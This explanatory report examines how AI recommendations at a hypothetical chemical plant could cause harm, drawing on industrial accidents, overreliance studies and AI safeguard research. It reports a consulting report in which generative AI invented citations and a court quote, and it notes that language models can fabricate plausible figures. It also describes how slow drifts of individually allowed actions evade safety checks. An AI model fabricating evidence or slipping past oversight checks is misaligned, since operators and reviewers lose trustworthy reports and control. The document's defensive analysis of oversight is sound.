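People often skip a check that takes as much work as doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five maze studies with 731 people. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

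In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large ones, it reduced these mistakes, because following a line is much easier than solving a large maze. A written version of the path ("left, up, right, up") didn't help, since people had to trace every step themselves. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong exit.

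People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered may have failed because only the most accurate 10% of people received it, so extra care on any one answer was less likely to earn them money.

At the invented plant, a page of text about heat transfer is like the written path, while a chart of past reactor temperatures at each flow is more like the drawn path. If the chart reduced the time per check from ten minutes to two, an operator with three free hours in a shift could check 90 of the optimiser's 144 recommendations instead of 18.

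However, every wrong path in the maze had a visible mistake, whereas scale in a cooling jacket doesn't show up on a chart of temperatures recorded before it formed. An operator could check the recommendation against that chart in two minutes, find that everything matches, and become more confident in a bad setpoint.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

False references are among the easiest errors to check for, but they can still get through professional review. From December 2024 to June 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, including the computer system that automates welfare penalties, for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. According to Paoli (2025) in Fortune, the $290,000 report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a fabricated quote from a federal court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged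 using generative AI in the report, according to the Australian Computer Society.

Chris Rudge, an academic, first spotted the errors by cross-checking the citations, according to BusinessNow.mt. On 26 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) replaced the report with a version that had corrected references and footnotes. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

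Deloitte also said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This may be true, because the review examined the welfare system itself. But if the recommendations stand without the false references, those references were never the reasons for them and only made the report look better supported.

The same could happen with a due diligence report on the invented plant. Looking up 20 references at five minutes each takes less than two hours, but someone has to be assigned to do it. That person also has to check that each reference applies, because a real manual can describe a different reactor. The troubleshooting assistants tested earlier had a similar problem, often naming a real step that didn't apply.

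### What a checkable rationale contains

A useful rationale for a process change includes the mechanism, the range of the data, the assumptions, the safety limits affected, and an observation that would prove it wrong. None of these experiments tested that format, but it gives the reader specific points to check against the plant.

A poor rationale for the invented plant might read:

> Analysis of historical data shows that the reactor receives more cooling than it needs. Reducing the flow to 80 m³/h will save significant energy while keeping the reactor safe, in line with industry best practice.

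An operator can't check this because it doesn't say which data it means, how hot the reactor will get or what counts as safe. A better version, again with invented numbers, would be:

| Part | Rationale for 80 m³/h | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Less water carries away less heat. Cutting the flow from 100 to 80 m³/h should warm the reactor from 74 to 79 °C and save $13 an hour. | Ask whether the direction makes sense |
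| Data range | In three years, the plant has run at 78–82 m³/h for 210 hours, always with incoming water below 15 °C and production below 90% of capacity. | Search the historian |
| Assumptions | The jacket is as clean as it was in those hours. Incoming water and production stay in the same range. | Look up the last cleaning and today's readings |
| Safety limits affected | The margin below the 80 °C limit shrinks from 6 °C to 1 °C. The model's typical error is 2 °C. | Compare with the operating envelope and the model's past errors |
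| What would prove it wrong | The model predicts 76 °C at 90 m³/h. If the reactor averages more than 78 °C over a shift at that flow, in the conditions above, go back to 100 m³/h. | Run the trial at 90 m³/h before trying 80 |

The change looks less justified in the better version, because the one-degree margin is smaller than the model's typical error of two degrees. An operator can see that in seconds, and the plant might then stay at 90 m³/h.

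Stating the mechanism would probably have exposed the error in the hot-feed case, because the explanation would have had to be that less cooling water makes a reactor cooler. The plant had often run at the recommended flow, so the data range would not have revealed the problem.

A list of assumptions has a similar weakness, since nobody can list an assumption they haven't thought of. The last part of the rationale partly makes up for this. If scale has built up in the jacket, the reactor will run hotter in the trial than predicted, so the engineers can see that something is wrong even if none of them has thought of scale.

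A language model can fill in such a table with invented figures as easily as it can write the poor version. A figure like "210 hours" looks like the result of a search even if no one ran one. The software should therefore take the figures directly from the historian and the optimiser, and show the search so that a reader can repeat it.

A table like this works better for approving a range of flows than for approving each new setpoint. It also works for proposals that don't involve setpoints, such as the plan to cut the night shift from five operators to four. The observation that would prove that plan wrong could be an emergency drill that four people can't complete.

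## How does an accepted recommendation cause physical harm?

An accepted recommendation can make dangerous conditions more common, or it can make people and equipment less able to stop those conditions from causing an accident. At the invented plant, the lower cooling flow makes overheating more likely, and the smaller night shift leaves fewer people to notice it and act. A single value-creation plan can contain both changes.

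### Four routes to harm

#### A changed setpoint

When an operator enters 80 m³/h, the reactor warms to about 79 °C and normally stays there. It becomes dangerous when something else goes wrong, such as a pump losing power on a hot afternoon.

A hotter reaction gives off heat faster. As a rough rule, its rate doubles with every 10 °C, whereas the heat that the jacket removes rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the water. Suppose the reactor is steady at 79 °C and the water in the jacket averages 69 °C. Compared with that steady state, the amounts of heat are:

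| Reactor temperature | Heat given off | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|
| 79 °C | 1 | 1 |
| 84 °C | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 89 °C | 2 | 2 |
| 99 °C | 4 | 3 |

If a brief disturbance warms the reactor to 84 °C, the jacket removes more heat than the reaction gives off, and the reactor cools back down. Above 89 °C, the reaction gives off more heat than the jacket can remove, so the reactor gets hotter and the reaction speeds up further. Engineers call this a thermal runaway, and it can burst a vessel.

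The lower flow also leaves operators less time to respond. Suppose the plant has an alarm at 78 °C and an automatic trip at 86 °C that stops the feed. With the reactor at 79 °C, the alarm would sound all day, so somebody would probably raise its threshold to 82 °C. If a fault then warms the reactor by 1 °C a minute, operators have four minutes between the alarm and the trip instead of eight.

#### A changed procedure or material

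At a batch plant, software might recommend adding the raw materials over two hours instead of three. The reaction would give off the same heat in two-thirds of the time, so the cooling jacket would have to remove 50% more heat per hour. A cheaper raw material can have a similar effect if it contains an impurity that speeds up the reaction. The control screen may still show every setpoint inside the operating envelope, because engineers set the envelope for the old recipe.

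Software can also recommend dropping a step that looks like a waste of time. The reason for the step may be in an old accident report that nobody at the plant has read.

#### Deferred maintenance

Putting off maintenance usually has no visible effect at first, which makes it look safe. A worn pump gives some warning because it vibrates or loses pressure, but a broken trip looks just like a working one until the plant needs it, so technicians have to test it.

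Suppose a trip breaks about once in 50 years, and technicians test it once a year. When it breaks, it stays broken for six months on average before a test reveals the fault. The chance that it's broken at any given moment is therefore about:

(1/50 per year) × ½ year = 0.01

If a maintenance planner recommends testing every three years instead, the average delay becomes 18 months and the chance rises to 0.03. The plant does a third as many tests, and its records show fewer faults because it checks for them less often.

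#### Reduced staffing

On most nights, four operators can do the work of five. The fifth is needed during start-ups, or when two things go wrong at once. Software that learns from the average workload will tend to recommend four. If the plant accepts, the remaining operators may also work more overtime, so they are more tired when something goes wrong.

### Harm without an explosion

Some recommendations hurt people slowly. If a plant postpones replacing a pump seal, workers may breathe a little leaking vapour on every shift. If it runs a reactor hotter, the reactor may form more of a by-product that the laboratory doesn't test for, and the plant then sells customers a product that contains the by-product but still meets specification. Neighbours may breathe fumes from many small releases.

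Alarms and automatic shutdowns offer little protection against harm that builds up slowly, because engineers set them for sudden events. For example, the US limit for workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, is an average of 1 part per million over a shift. A flammable-gas detector commonly sounds at a tenth of the lowest concentration that can burn, or about 1,200 parts per million for benzene, so workers could breathe hundreds of times the legal limit without setting it off.

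An illness that appears after years of work is also much harder to trace to its cause than an explosion, which happens at a specific time and place. A worker who falls ill after 15 years may have worked under three owners and dozens of setpoints.

### How much do protection layers help?

Engineers often estimate the risk of a sudden accident by multiplying how often a dangerous event begins by the chance that each protection layer fails to stop it:

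accidents per year = f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

At the invented plant, the reactor overheats f times a year. The operator's response to the alarm fails with probability p₁, the automatic trip with probability p₂ and the pressure relief valve with probability p₃. Suppose p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ and p₃ are each 0.01. It is reasonable to assume that the operator is the most likely to fail. In its 2007 report on the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) cites an industry ranking that puts operating procedures among the least reliable safeguards, because they depend on people acting correctly while busy, stressed or tired.

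The table shows how the risk grows as the new owner adds more of its plan:

| Situation | Overheating | Operator fails | Trip fails | Relief fails | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | Once in 10 years | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | One per million years |
| Lower cooling flow | Once a year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | One per 100,000 years |
| Also a staffing cut, so nobody responds to the alarm | Once a year | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | One per 10,000 years |
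| Also safety tests every three years instead of every year | Once a year | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | One per 1,100 years |

One accident per million years means a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each year. The full plan makes an accident 900 times as likely.

Separate reviews could easily miss this increase. If the plant had otherwise stayed as it was before the purchase, either the lower flow or the staffing cut would give one accident per 100,000 years, and the longer test interval would give one per 110,000 years. Three reviewers who each looked at one change might all find the risk acceptable.

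#### When the layers fail together

The multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. The cause of the overheating must also not disable the layers.

A faulty plan can easily break this assumption. The lower flow makes overheating more frequent and halves the operator's time to respond, so p₁ would probably rise even without a staffing cut. Similarly, if the optimiser and the alarm share a thermometer that reads 5 °C too low, the optimiser reduces the flow too far and the alarm sounds too late.

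Suppose the plan also replaces the maintenance crew with a cheaper contractor who services both the trip and the relief valve. With yearly tests, the chance that both fail independently is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If a mistake by the contractor disables both in one of every 1,000 overheating events, the total chance that both fail rises to about 11 in 10,000. With nobody responding to the alarm, the plant would average one accident about every 900 years instead of every 10,000. Making the trip ten times as reliable would hardly change this, because the shared mistake causes most of the risk.

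A layer can also be in perfect condition but inadequate for the job. If the new recipe produces gas faster than the relief valve can release it, the valve will fail to protect the vessel every time.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. For over three hours, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower while none flowed out. The tower overflowed, and relief valves released the liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overflowed too, and vapour from the liquid exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

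Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the level indicator showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the tower contained 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm didn't sound, and the sight glass workers could have used to check the level was too dirty to read. The tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level.

Those three instruments depended on the same neglected maintenance, so their failures were not independent. If they had been, and each instrument had failed in one start-up in ten, all three would have failed together in only one start-up in 1,000. CSB investigators found that managers knew the level indicator and the glass were faulty but started the unit without repairing them. The relief valves opened, but the drum they discharged into was too small. In 2002, BP engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, but the company chose a cheaper option.

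#### Cost cuts after a merger

The refinery belonged to Amoco until the company merged with BP in 1999. In 1994, a consultant's study for Amoco compared its staffing with industry benchmarks, much as the invented plant's value-creation plan does. Matching the leanest quarter of the industry would have meant cutting 18% of the jobs at Texas City and another refinery to save $22–33 million. This would have left crews with nobody spare for busy periods.

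After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. One refinery's leader thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target, partly by combining two control-board jobs into one. By BP's assessment, routine work on the operator's three units took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. On the day of the explosion, the operator was working his 29th consecutive day and also had to handle the start-up.

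BP had reviewed some of these changes in advance. A management-of-change review in 2001 called for two board operators at every planned start-up, but managers didn't apply this to the section that exploded. They never formally reviewed the safety effects of the budget cuts. CSB concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed its changes to staffing, policy and organisation. According to CSB's *Investigation Digest*, only one of its 26 recommendations from the case was still open in March 2025, a request that OSHA require such reviews.

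BP's own final report instead emphasised that staff had not followed procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). EHS Today's *CSB* adds that a BP spokesperson disputed the role of budget cuts because the company's investigation had not identified them as a root cause. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an operator did leave the outlet valve closed. But blaming him alone leaves out the false readings, his workload and the missing colleague.

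There is strong evidence that the cuts weakened several safeguards at once. It is less clear how much they raised the chance of an explosion, because the refinery had serious problems before the merger. The open stack was a 1950s design that Amoco had kept when it replaced the equipment in 1997, and most start-ups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower. AI did not recommend any of the cuts, but the case is still a reason to worry about software that compares staffing or maintenance costs across plants, because people using ordinary benchmarks made similar recommendations and managers acted on them.

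In July 2004, managers at Texas City reported their best injury rate ever. That rate was weak evidence about the risk of explosions, and so is the fall in injuries after private equity buyouts.

### Marshall, 2010

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst in Marshall, Michigan. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes two separate failures involving technical advice: engineers had accepted an overly optimistic calculation, and control-room staff rejected a correct leak alarm.

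#### A crack that could supposedly wait

In 2005, an inspection tool travelling through the pipe found six crack-like defects, the longest 51.6 inches, in the section that later burst. Enbridge calculated the pressure at which each defect would burst the pipe and dug up the pipe only if the result was below 796 pounds per square inch (psi). For corrosion, it had to dig if the result was below 867 psi. The result for the longest defect was between those figures, so Enbridge did not dig up the pipe there.

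The calculation had several faults. It used the inspection tool's figure for the wall thickness, 0.285 inches, instead of the nominal 0.25 inches, which added 14% to the pressure the pipe could supposedly withstand. Enbridge also ignored the tool's margin of error and the metal that corrosion had removed around the crack. NTSB investigators repeated the calculation and found that correcting any one of these faults would have put the crack on the list for digging.

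Human review made things worse because a supervisor changed the classification of the defect. A junior analyst at the inspection contractor had classified it as a cluster of cracks, and the supervisor changed this to a single crack-like defect. Under Enbridge's rules, the original classification would probably have led the company to dig up the pipe.

By July 2010, the crack had grown through 84% of the pipe wall. During a planned shutdown, an operator raised the setpoint of a pressure control valve from 50 to 200 psi. About 45 seconds later, the pipe burst at a recorded pressure of 486 psi, below its operating limit of 624 psi. The change was routine and within the approved limits, but the pipe could no longer withstand every pressure those limits allowed.

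This crack is the best parallel of the three accidents to an optimiser's bad recommendation. The engineers had a precise number that supported putting off an expensive job, and it stayed wrong for five years without anyone seeing a problem. Either a machine-learning model or a formula that engineers apply themselves could produce the same kind of error.

#### An alarm that people explained away

Enbridge's leak-detection software, which compared the oil entering the pipe with the oil leaving it, raised an alarm within about five minutes of the burst. The analyst on duty attributed the alarm to column separation, a gap of vapour in the pipe. The alarm then cleared because the flow had stopped, which seemed to confirm his explanation.

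The next morning, staff on another shift restarted the line. More alarms appeared, and pressure beyond the break stayed close to zero. A second analyst called the alarm false and suggested restarting with more pumping power, and his colleagues accepted this. The two restarts lasted 1.5 hours in total and released 81% of the 843,000 gallons that escaped. When a shift leader asked whether to send someone to walk along the pipe, a regional manager said he didn't think so and approved a third start. Before it began, a gas company worker called to report oil in a creek, more than 17 hours after the pipe had burst.

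Enbridge already required operators to shut the line down if they couldn't close a vapour gap within ten minutes, which should have prevented most of this. The company adopted the rule after a 1991 spill in Minnesota, where staff had also blamed column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for more than an hour, according to The Tyee (2012). In 2010, staff instead used a draft procedure that allowed them to pump for longer.

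The staff had some reason to doubt the alarm. The analyst considered the software unreliable during column separation, and the line had experienced three in the previous year. A pipeline expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* said that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false.

But an alarm that is probably false can still be worth checking. The Marshall clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012. If one alarm in 100 came from a leak that expensive, ignoring every alarm would cost an average of about $7.7 million per alarm. The true average is lower, because most leaks are much smaller and some of the oil at Marshall escaped before the first restart. But even a hundredth of $7.7 million, or about $77,000, would probably pay for someone to check.

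The fumes reached local residents, and about 320 people reported symptoms such as headaches, nausea and breathing problems. The first emergency call about the smell came three and a half hours after the burst. Firefighters searched with a flammable gas detector and found nothing, because the detector would probably have had to be very close to the oil to react.

The events in the control room show how a colleague's plausible explanation can spread through a team and lead it to take a harmful action. They are not an example of people trusting software too much, since the software's output about the leak was correct. A language-model assistant could generate a plausible explanation just as readily, but the accident provides no evidence about how often people would accept it.

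### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and led to the largest offshore oil spill in US history. In this case, managers had rejected advice from a computer model.

Halliburton, the contractor that cemented BP's well, had used software to simulate the job. The results suggested that BP needed more centralisers, which hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. Halliburton's engineer recommended 21. BP had six and flew 15 more to the rig, but a manager decided against using them. He thought they were the wrong type and would take about ten hours to install.

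The presidential commission that investigated the disaster criticised how BP made this decision but couldn't establish that the missing centralisers caused the blowout, so the case doesn't prove that following the model would have saved the rig. Still, it shows that not every rejected recommendation is a success for human oversight. People can reject cautious advice to save ten hours, just as they can accept risky advice to save $13 an hour.

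The crew later misread a pressure test that should have warned them about the well. As people did at Marshall, they found a harmless explanation for the warning, attributing the abnormal pressure to a "bladder effect" that the commission's experts rejected.

### Why accident records may not mention AI

None of these accidents involved modern AI. Any count of industrial accidents caused by AI advice would be hard to trust, because accident records are poorly suited to showing that cause.

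Records often cover only the last person or machine involved. On OSHA's injury form, employers name the object or substance that directly harmed the worker and can describe what happened, but no question is about software. At the invented plant, the control system would record that an operator entered 80 m³/h. It might not record that an optimiser had recommended the number, or that a board had set the energy target behind it.

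Tracing a decision further back takes a lot of work. The Texas City investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. A small fire that injures one person is unlikely to get such an investigation, and companies may not look into near misses at all. The unit at Texas City had eight serious releases between 1994 and 2004, and the company investigated only three of them. The company had also never switched on the reporting feature in its software for tracking how often the plant left its operating envelope.

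An accident becomes harder to trace to a recommendation as time passes. More than ten years separated the staffing study at Texas City from the explosion. An optimiser that engineers retrain every week would go through about 540 versions in that time, and the plant may not have kept the one that produced the recommendation. Even with the right version, investigators would need to know what data it had received, what the operator saw on the screen and what the plant would have done without the recommendation.

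Vendors and plant owners may also keep their findings private, particularly during a lawsuit. Harm that develops slowly is the most likely to go unrecorded, because doctors who treat a worker's illness rarely know which software recommended a solvent or a delay in replacing a seal.

Reporters who learn that a plant uses AI may also blame the AI for an accident that a corroded pipe would have caused anyway. An incident database that relies on news reports could therefore include some accidents that AI didn't cause and miss others in which an operator took the blame for following the AI's advice.

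## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

The best-supported safeguards are limits that the AI can't change and small trials in conditions where its advice departs from normal practice. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, cooling systems in buildings, and hospitals. It is a better guide to how each safeguard can fail than to how many accidents that safeguard would prevent at a chemical plant.

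### The 2025 government guidance

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. Its four principles are to understand the particular risks of AI, check that AI suits the job, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a fallback in place. Under the guidance, companies should first consider whether an established tool would do. NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, summarised this as using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

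CISA suggests putting the output of more passive systems, such as those that only make recommendations, through the plant's existing change management process, which US law already requires for many changes at hazardous sites. It urges caution with AI that acts directly on control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". For these systems, it wants safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to trigger human intervention.

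The guidance gives its strongest warning about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent facts. It doesn't define which decisions count as safety decisions. Deciding whether to trip a reactor clearly does. Lowering the cooling flow to save energy is harder to classify, because it looks like a business decision but brings the reactor at the hypothetical plant within one degree of its limit.

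CISA also advises companies to:

- test AI on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the plant
- set thresholds at which the plant goes back to running without AI
- log what the AI received and recommended, under an identity separate from any user's
- require vendors to disclose signs that a product can give improper advice

The log would let accident investigators match the 80 m³/h that an operator entered with the recommendation behind it.

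These safeguards are voluntary. CISA leaves companies to choose their own thresholds and doesn't report how much any measure reduces accidents. It recommends asking for the reasons behind an AI's output, but calls it "an open question" whether explanation tools are adequate for industrial equipment. Its worked example, a tool that predicts generator failures, lists only the risk of replacing equipment too early. Missing a failing part would be more dangerous, and the example's goal of cutting maintenance costs by 15% could encourage a company to put off repairs.

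Change management is too slow to handle a recommendation every five minutes, so people have to approve a range in advance, and something other than the AI has to enforce it.

### Limits outside the AI

A separate program or the plant's control system compares each proposed setpoint with fixed limits and rejects any outside them. This check works whether the error comes from a bad objective, a wrong model or a typing mistake, as long as somebody thought to set the relevant limit.

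In the live cooling trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, the AI had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. The building's own control system then checked each action and could change it. To allow for uncertainty, the researchers trained ten versions of the model, and the more their predictions of a future reading differed, the further the prediction had to stay from the limit. The AI broke the sensor limits about as often as the old controller. The trials were too short to show how much each safeguard contributed.

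Writing the limits took a lot of work. Building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action. Others stopped it from doing things the old controller did routinely, so the team had to relax them.

A more elaborate check simulates what would happen if a recommendation were followed. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested one on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets. A program copied the column's current state, simulated the next 30 minutes and blocked the proposal if it would break any of nine limits. In one set of conditions, the model tended to drift from the correct target, and the check cut the error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.77.

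The check blocked 590 proposals in the main set of runs. It replaced 318 off-target proposals with the correct target. Another 221 proposals were already correct, so blocking them changed nothing. The other 51 blocks ended the run because the check had no earlier setting to fall back on. Nearly all of these happened because one limit was set exactly at the product specification, so even the correct setting counted as a violation.

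The check also evaluated each proposal separately, so the early steps of a slow drift all passed. By the time the check intervened, the "last accepted" setting had drifted too, and in one case the check blocked the model's proposal to return to the correct target. A plant should therefore fall back on a setting that people have approved, not the last one the software accepted.

#### A challenge to the line on language models

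In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) argues that language models can handle plant faults without a person. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, tested them on a standard simulated plant. The models could change setpoints within limits, start approved procedures or switch on protective functions that engineers had already built, but they couldn't move valves directly. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the plant within its limits in all 39 runs, and did so again when Alhazmi removed the outside checks.

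Across all the models, 3 of 156 runs ended in an automatic shutdown. Two of these shutdowns came from sequences of actions that the checks had allowed one by one, a weakness Rosenthal also found.

The results are impressive, but they don't justify dropping either the checks or CISA's advice. A system with a true failure rate of about 7% could still get through 39 runs without failing, and the study doesn't measure how a simulation differs from a real plant. A simple table of rules also kept the plant within its limits, although it named the right cause in only 2 of the 15 serious fault runs, while Claude named it in all 15. A plant could use Claude to diagnose faults and let simpler software respond to them.

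Results for outside checks are also mixed. In *OperAItor* (2026), another simulation study, checks reduced plant stops for one small language model under the first test protocol. Under the second, the results were less consistent, and one check increased stops for a different model. The check that simulated the next 30 minutes used a matched copy of the simulated plant, but no real plant has a matched copy. If the optimiser and the simulator both leave out scale build-up in the cooling jacket, the check will miss the resulting error.

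### Running the software without acting on it

In a silent trial, the software receives live data and makes recommendations, but nobody sees them. Engineers later compare its predictions with what happened. This can expose a model that did well on old records but performs poorly on current data.

The measured evidence comes from medicine. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts a kidney blockage in infants. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, the model's accuracy score fell from 0.90 on past data to 0.50 in the silent trial. The patients' ages and the image format had changed, among other things. After the researchers corrected for this, the score recovered to 0.85–0.91. In *DEPLOYR*, most of the scores for 12 hospital models were several percentage points lower in live use than on past data. One possible reason is that some data in the hospital's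 records wasn't available at the moment of prediction. The same could happen at a plant if the data historian records a laboratory result under the time of the sample, even though operators didn't get it until 12 hours later.

The main drawback of safeguards is delay. The silent run in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* took six months and covered 1,052 admissions. Comparable measurements from factories are hard to find.

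A silent trial tests the model only at the settings people choose. It can't show what would happen at the settings the software wants.

### Small steps in different conditions

A staged trial tests those settings in small steps. At the invented plant, engineers could cut the flow from 100 to 95 m³/h and then to 90, testing each reduced flow with warm and cool incoming water and at high and low production. At a week for each combination, the trial would take eight weeks, plus any wait for summer if the water is only warm then. It could still miss harm that builds up slowly, such as scale.

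The cooling trials are a good model for such a test. The AI and the old controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The savings were smaller when it was hot and demand was high, so a trial in cool weather alone would have overstated them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

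Other trials have been much shorter. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports experiments with an AI system for thermal power plants that lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, too short to include a change of season or even a change of shift.

### Automatic return to the old settings

Automatic handover takes control away from the AI when the other safeguards have missed something and the plant has started to go wrong. In the cooling trials, this happened if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. A person then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. Gamble and Gao add that in Google's data centres the handover was gradual, to avoid sudden changes.

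The return has to happen early enough to work. If a fault warms the invented plant's reactor by 1 °C a minute, a return at 81 °C starts to restore the cooling five minutes before the automatic trip at 86 °C. The return should also use a different thermometer from the optimiser, so that one faulty reading can't mislead both. In advisory mode, the software can only withdraw its advice and sound an alarm, and an operator has to turn the water back up.

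The old way of working must also remain possible. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes an industry report that cited a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. If the invented plant has also cut its night shift from five operators to four, it will still have one fewer operator than before when the flow returns to 100 m³/h.

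### Monitoring for drift

Comparing the model's predictions with measurements reveals drift only after a delay. Suppose scale warms the invented plant's reactor by 0.25 °C a month, and engineers set an alert for an average error of 1 °C to avoid constant false alarms. The alert would take four months to sound. By then, the reactor would have used up its 1 °C margin at 80 m³/h, whereas the 4 °C margin at 90 m³/h would last 16 months.

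Retraining can hide a faulty sensor. In the cooling trials, two water temperature sensors that should have agreed differed by 2 °F at times. The researchers retrained the AI every day, and it learned to allow for the difference, which helped it save energy. But a model that keeps adapting to a faulty thermometer will predict the faulty readings well, so comparing its predictions with those readings will show no drift. Engineers also need to compare the thermometer with another one.

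### Safeguards in the organisation

The case for the organisational safeguards rests on reasoning from past accidents and experiments, not on measurements of the safeguards themselves.

A plant can decide how closely to review a proposal by asking what would happen if it were wrong, instead of how large the change is. At the invented plant, the rule might be:

| If the advice is wrong, it could | Reviewer |
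|---|---|
| Waste energy or spoil a batch | Operator |
| Leave the reactor less than 4 °C below its limit (twice the model's typical error) | Process engineer |
| Weaken an alarm, a trip, a relief valve or the crew that responds | A team that includes a safety specialist |

This saves staff time for the proposals that matter most, but somebody has to put each proposal in the right row. At Marshall, a supervisor reclassified a defect, which probably kept the cracked pipe off the list of pipes to dig up. The legal duty to review a change applies whichever row the plant chooses.

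Someone who doesn't gain from the saving should give the safety approval. If the plant manager's bonus depends on the energy bill, the approver could be a safety engineer who reports to someone else and whose pay doesn't depend on it. The approver may be too cautious, because people will blame them for an accident but not for a lost saving, so the plant could require them to answer by a deadline and give a reason for each refusal. They also need to know the plant well, which is harder for someone from head office.

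To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, a plant can insert known errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The plant can include flawed change requests among those its engineers review, then withdraw them before anyone carries them out. Showing a dangerous setpoint to an operator would be reckless, because the operator might enter it. A reasonable estimate of the catch rate needs about 100 flawed requests, which would take 20 weeks at five a week and 100 hours of engineers' time at an hour each. Some of the errors should require specialist knowledge to spot.

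An owner of 20 plants can try a change at one before copying it to the rest. Delaying the change for a year at the other 19 would forgo about $2.2 million in savings if each plant could save $114,000. A year without an accident would be weak evidence that the change is safe, so engineers have to measure warning signs such as peak temperatures and the number of alarms. They should also run the trial at a difficult plant, with warm water and an old cooling jacket, because the easiest plant would give the best results but engineers would learn the least from it about the others.

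### What the safeguards cost

The invented plant could save about $114,000 a year at 80 m³/h. Suppose it adopts a 76 °C limit instead, which keeps the flow at 90 m³/h, runs the software silently for six months, and spends 200 hours of staff time on reviews and trials at $100 an hour. It then spends two hours a week on monitoring:

| | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Saving at 90 m³/h | $61,000 | $61,000 |
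| Lost during the silent trial | −$31,000 | – |
| Reviews and trials | −$20,000 | – |
| Monitoring | – | −$10,000 |
| Left over | $10,000 | $51,000 |

In later years, the safeguards cost $63,000 a year compared with running at 80 m³/h unchecked. If a serious accident costs $20 million, they pay for themselves if they reduce its yearly probability by about 0.3 percentage points. The lower flow adds far less risk than that if every alarm, trip and relief valve works as designed. The spending makes sense if those devices are less reliable than the plant believes, or if the accident would cost much more than $20 million.

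Gamble and Gao write that Google gave up some energy savings for safety by keeping its AI within a narrower operating range. Google's operators had found that carrying out the AI's recommendations by hand took too much effort. In Alhazmi's simulation, the model was more conservative than the plant's standard advanced controller and fed in about 19% less of one raw material during serious faults.

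Excessive review can also delay or block useful safety improvements. If the software correctly recommends overhauling a worn pump this week but the review takes six weeks, the plant runs the failing pump all that time. People who must fill out the same form for every small change may start signing without reading. In Alhazmi's simulation, basic control alone led to a shutdown in all 15 serious fault runs, so refusing every change would have been the worst choice.

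The delay caused by reviews is a good reason to set deadlines for them and give urgent safety proposals a faster route. It is a weaker reason to skip the review, because a change that sounds safer may not be. For example, more cooling can slow a reaction so much that raw material builds up in the reactor and later reacts all at once.

### Which safeguard would have exposed the hot-feed problem?

The invented plant's model had wrongly learned that less water makes the reactor cooler, so it recommended 40 m³/h even with hot feed, which would take the reactor three degrees over its limit. Most of the safeguards would have missed the error:

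| Safeguard | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits on the flow | The proposal passes, because the plant often runs at 40 m³/h |
| Ten models that check each other | They agree, because they all learned from the same records |
| Silent trial | The predictions look perfect, because operators still use 60 m³/h for hot feed and 40 for cool feed |
| Drift monitoring | No warning, because nothing has changed |
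| Review based on consequence | The predicted temperature is 7 °C below the limit, so only an operator reviews the proposal |
| Trial during a week of cool feed | The trial appears to succeed |
| Return to the old flow at 94 °C | The reactor overheats less, but the error has already reached it |
| Small step with hot feed | The error shows within the safe range |

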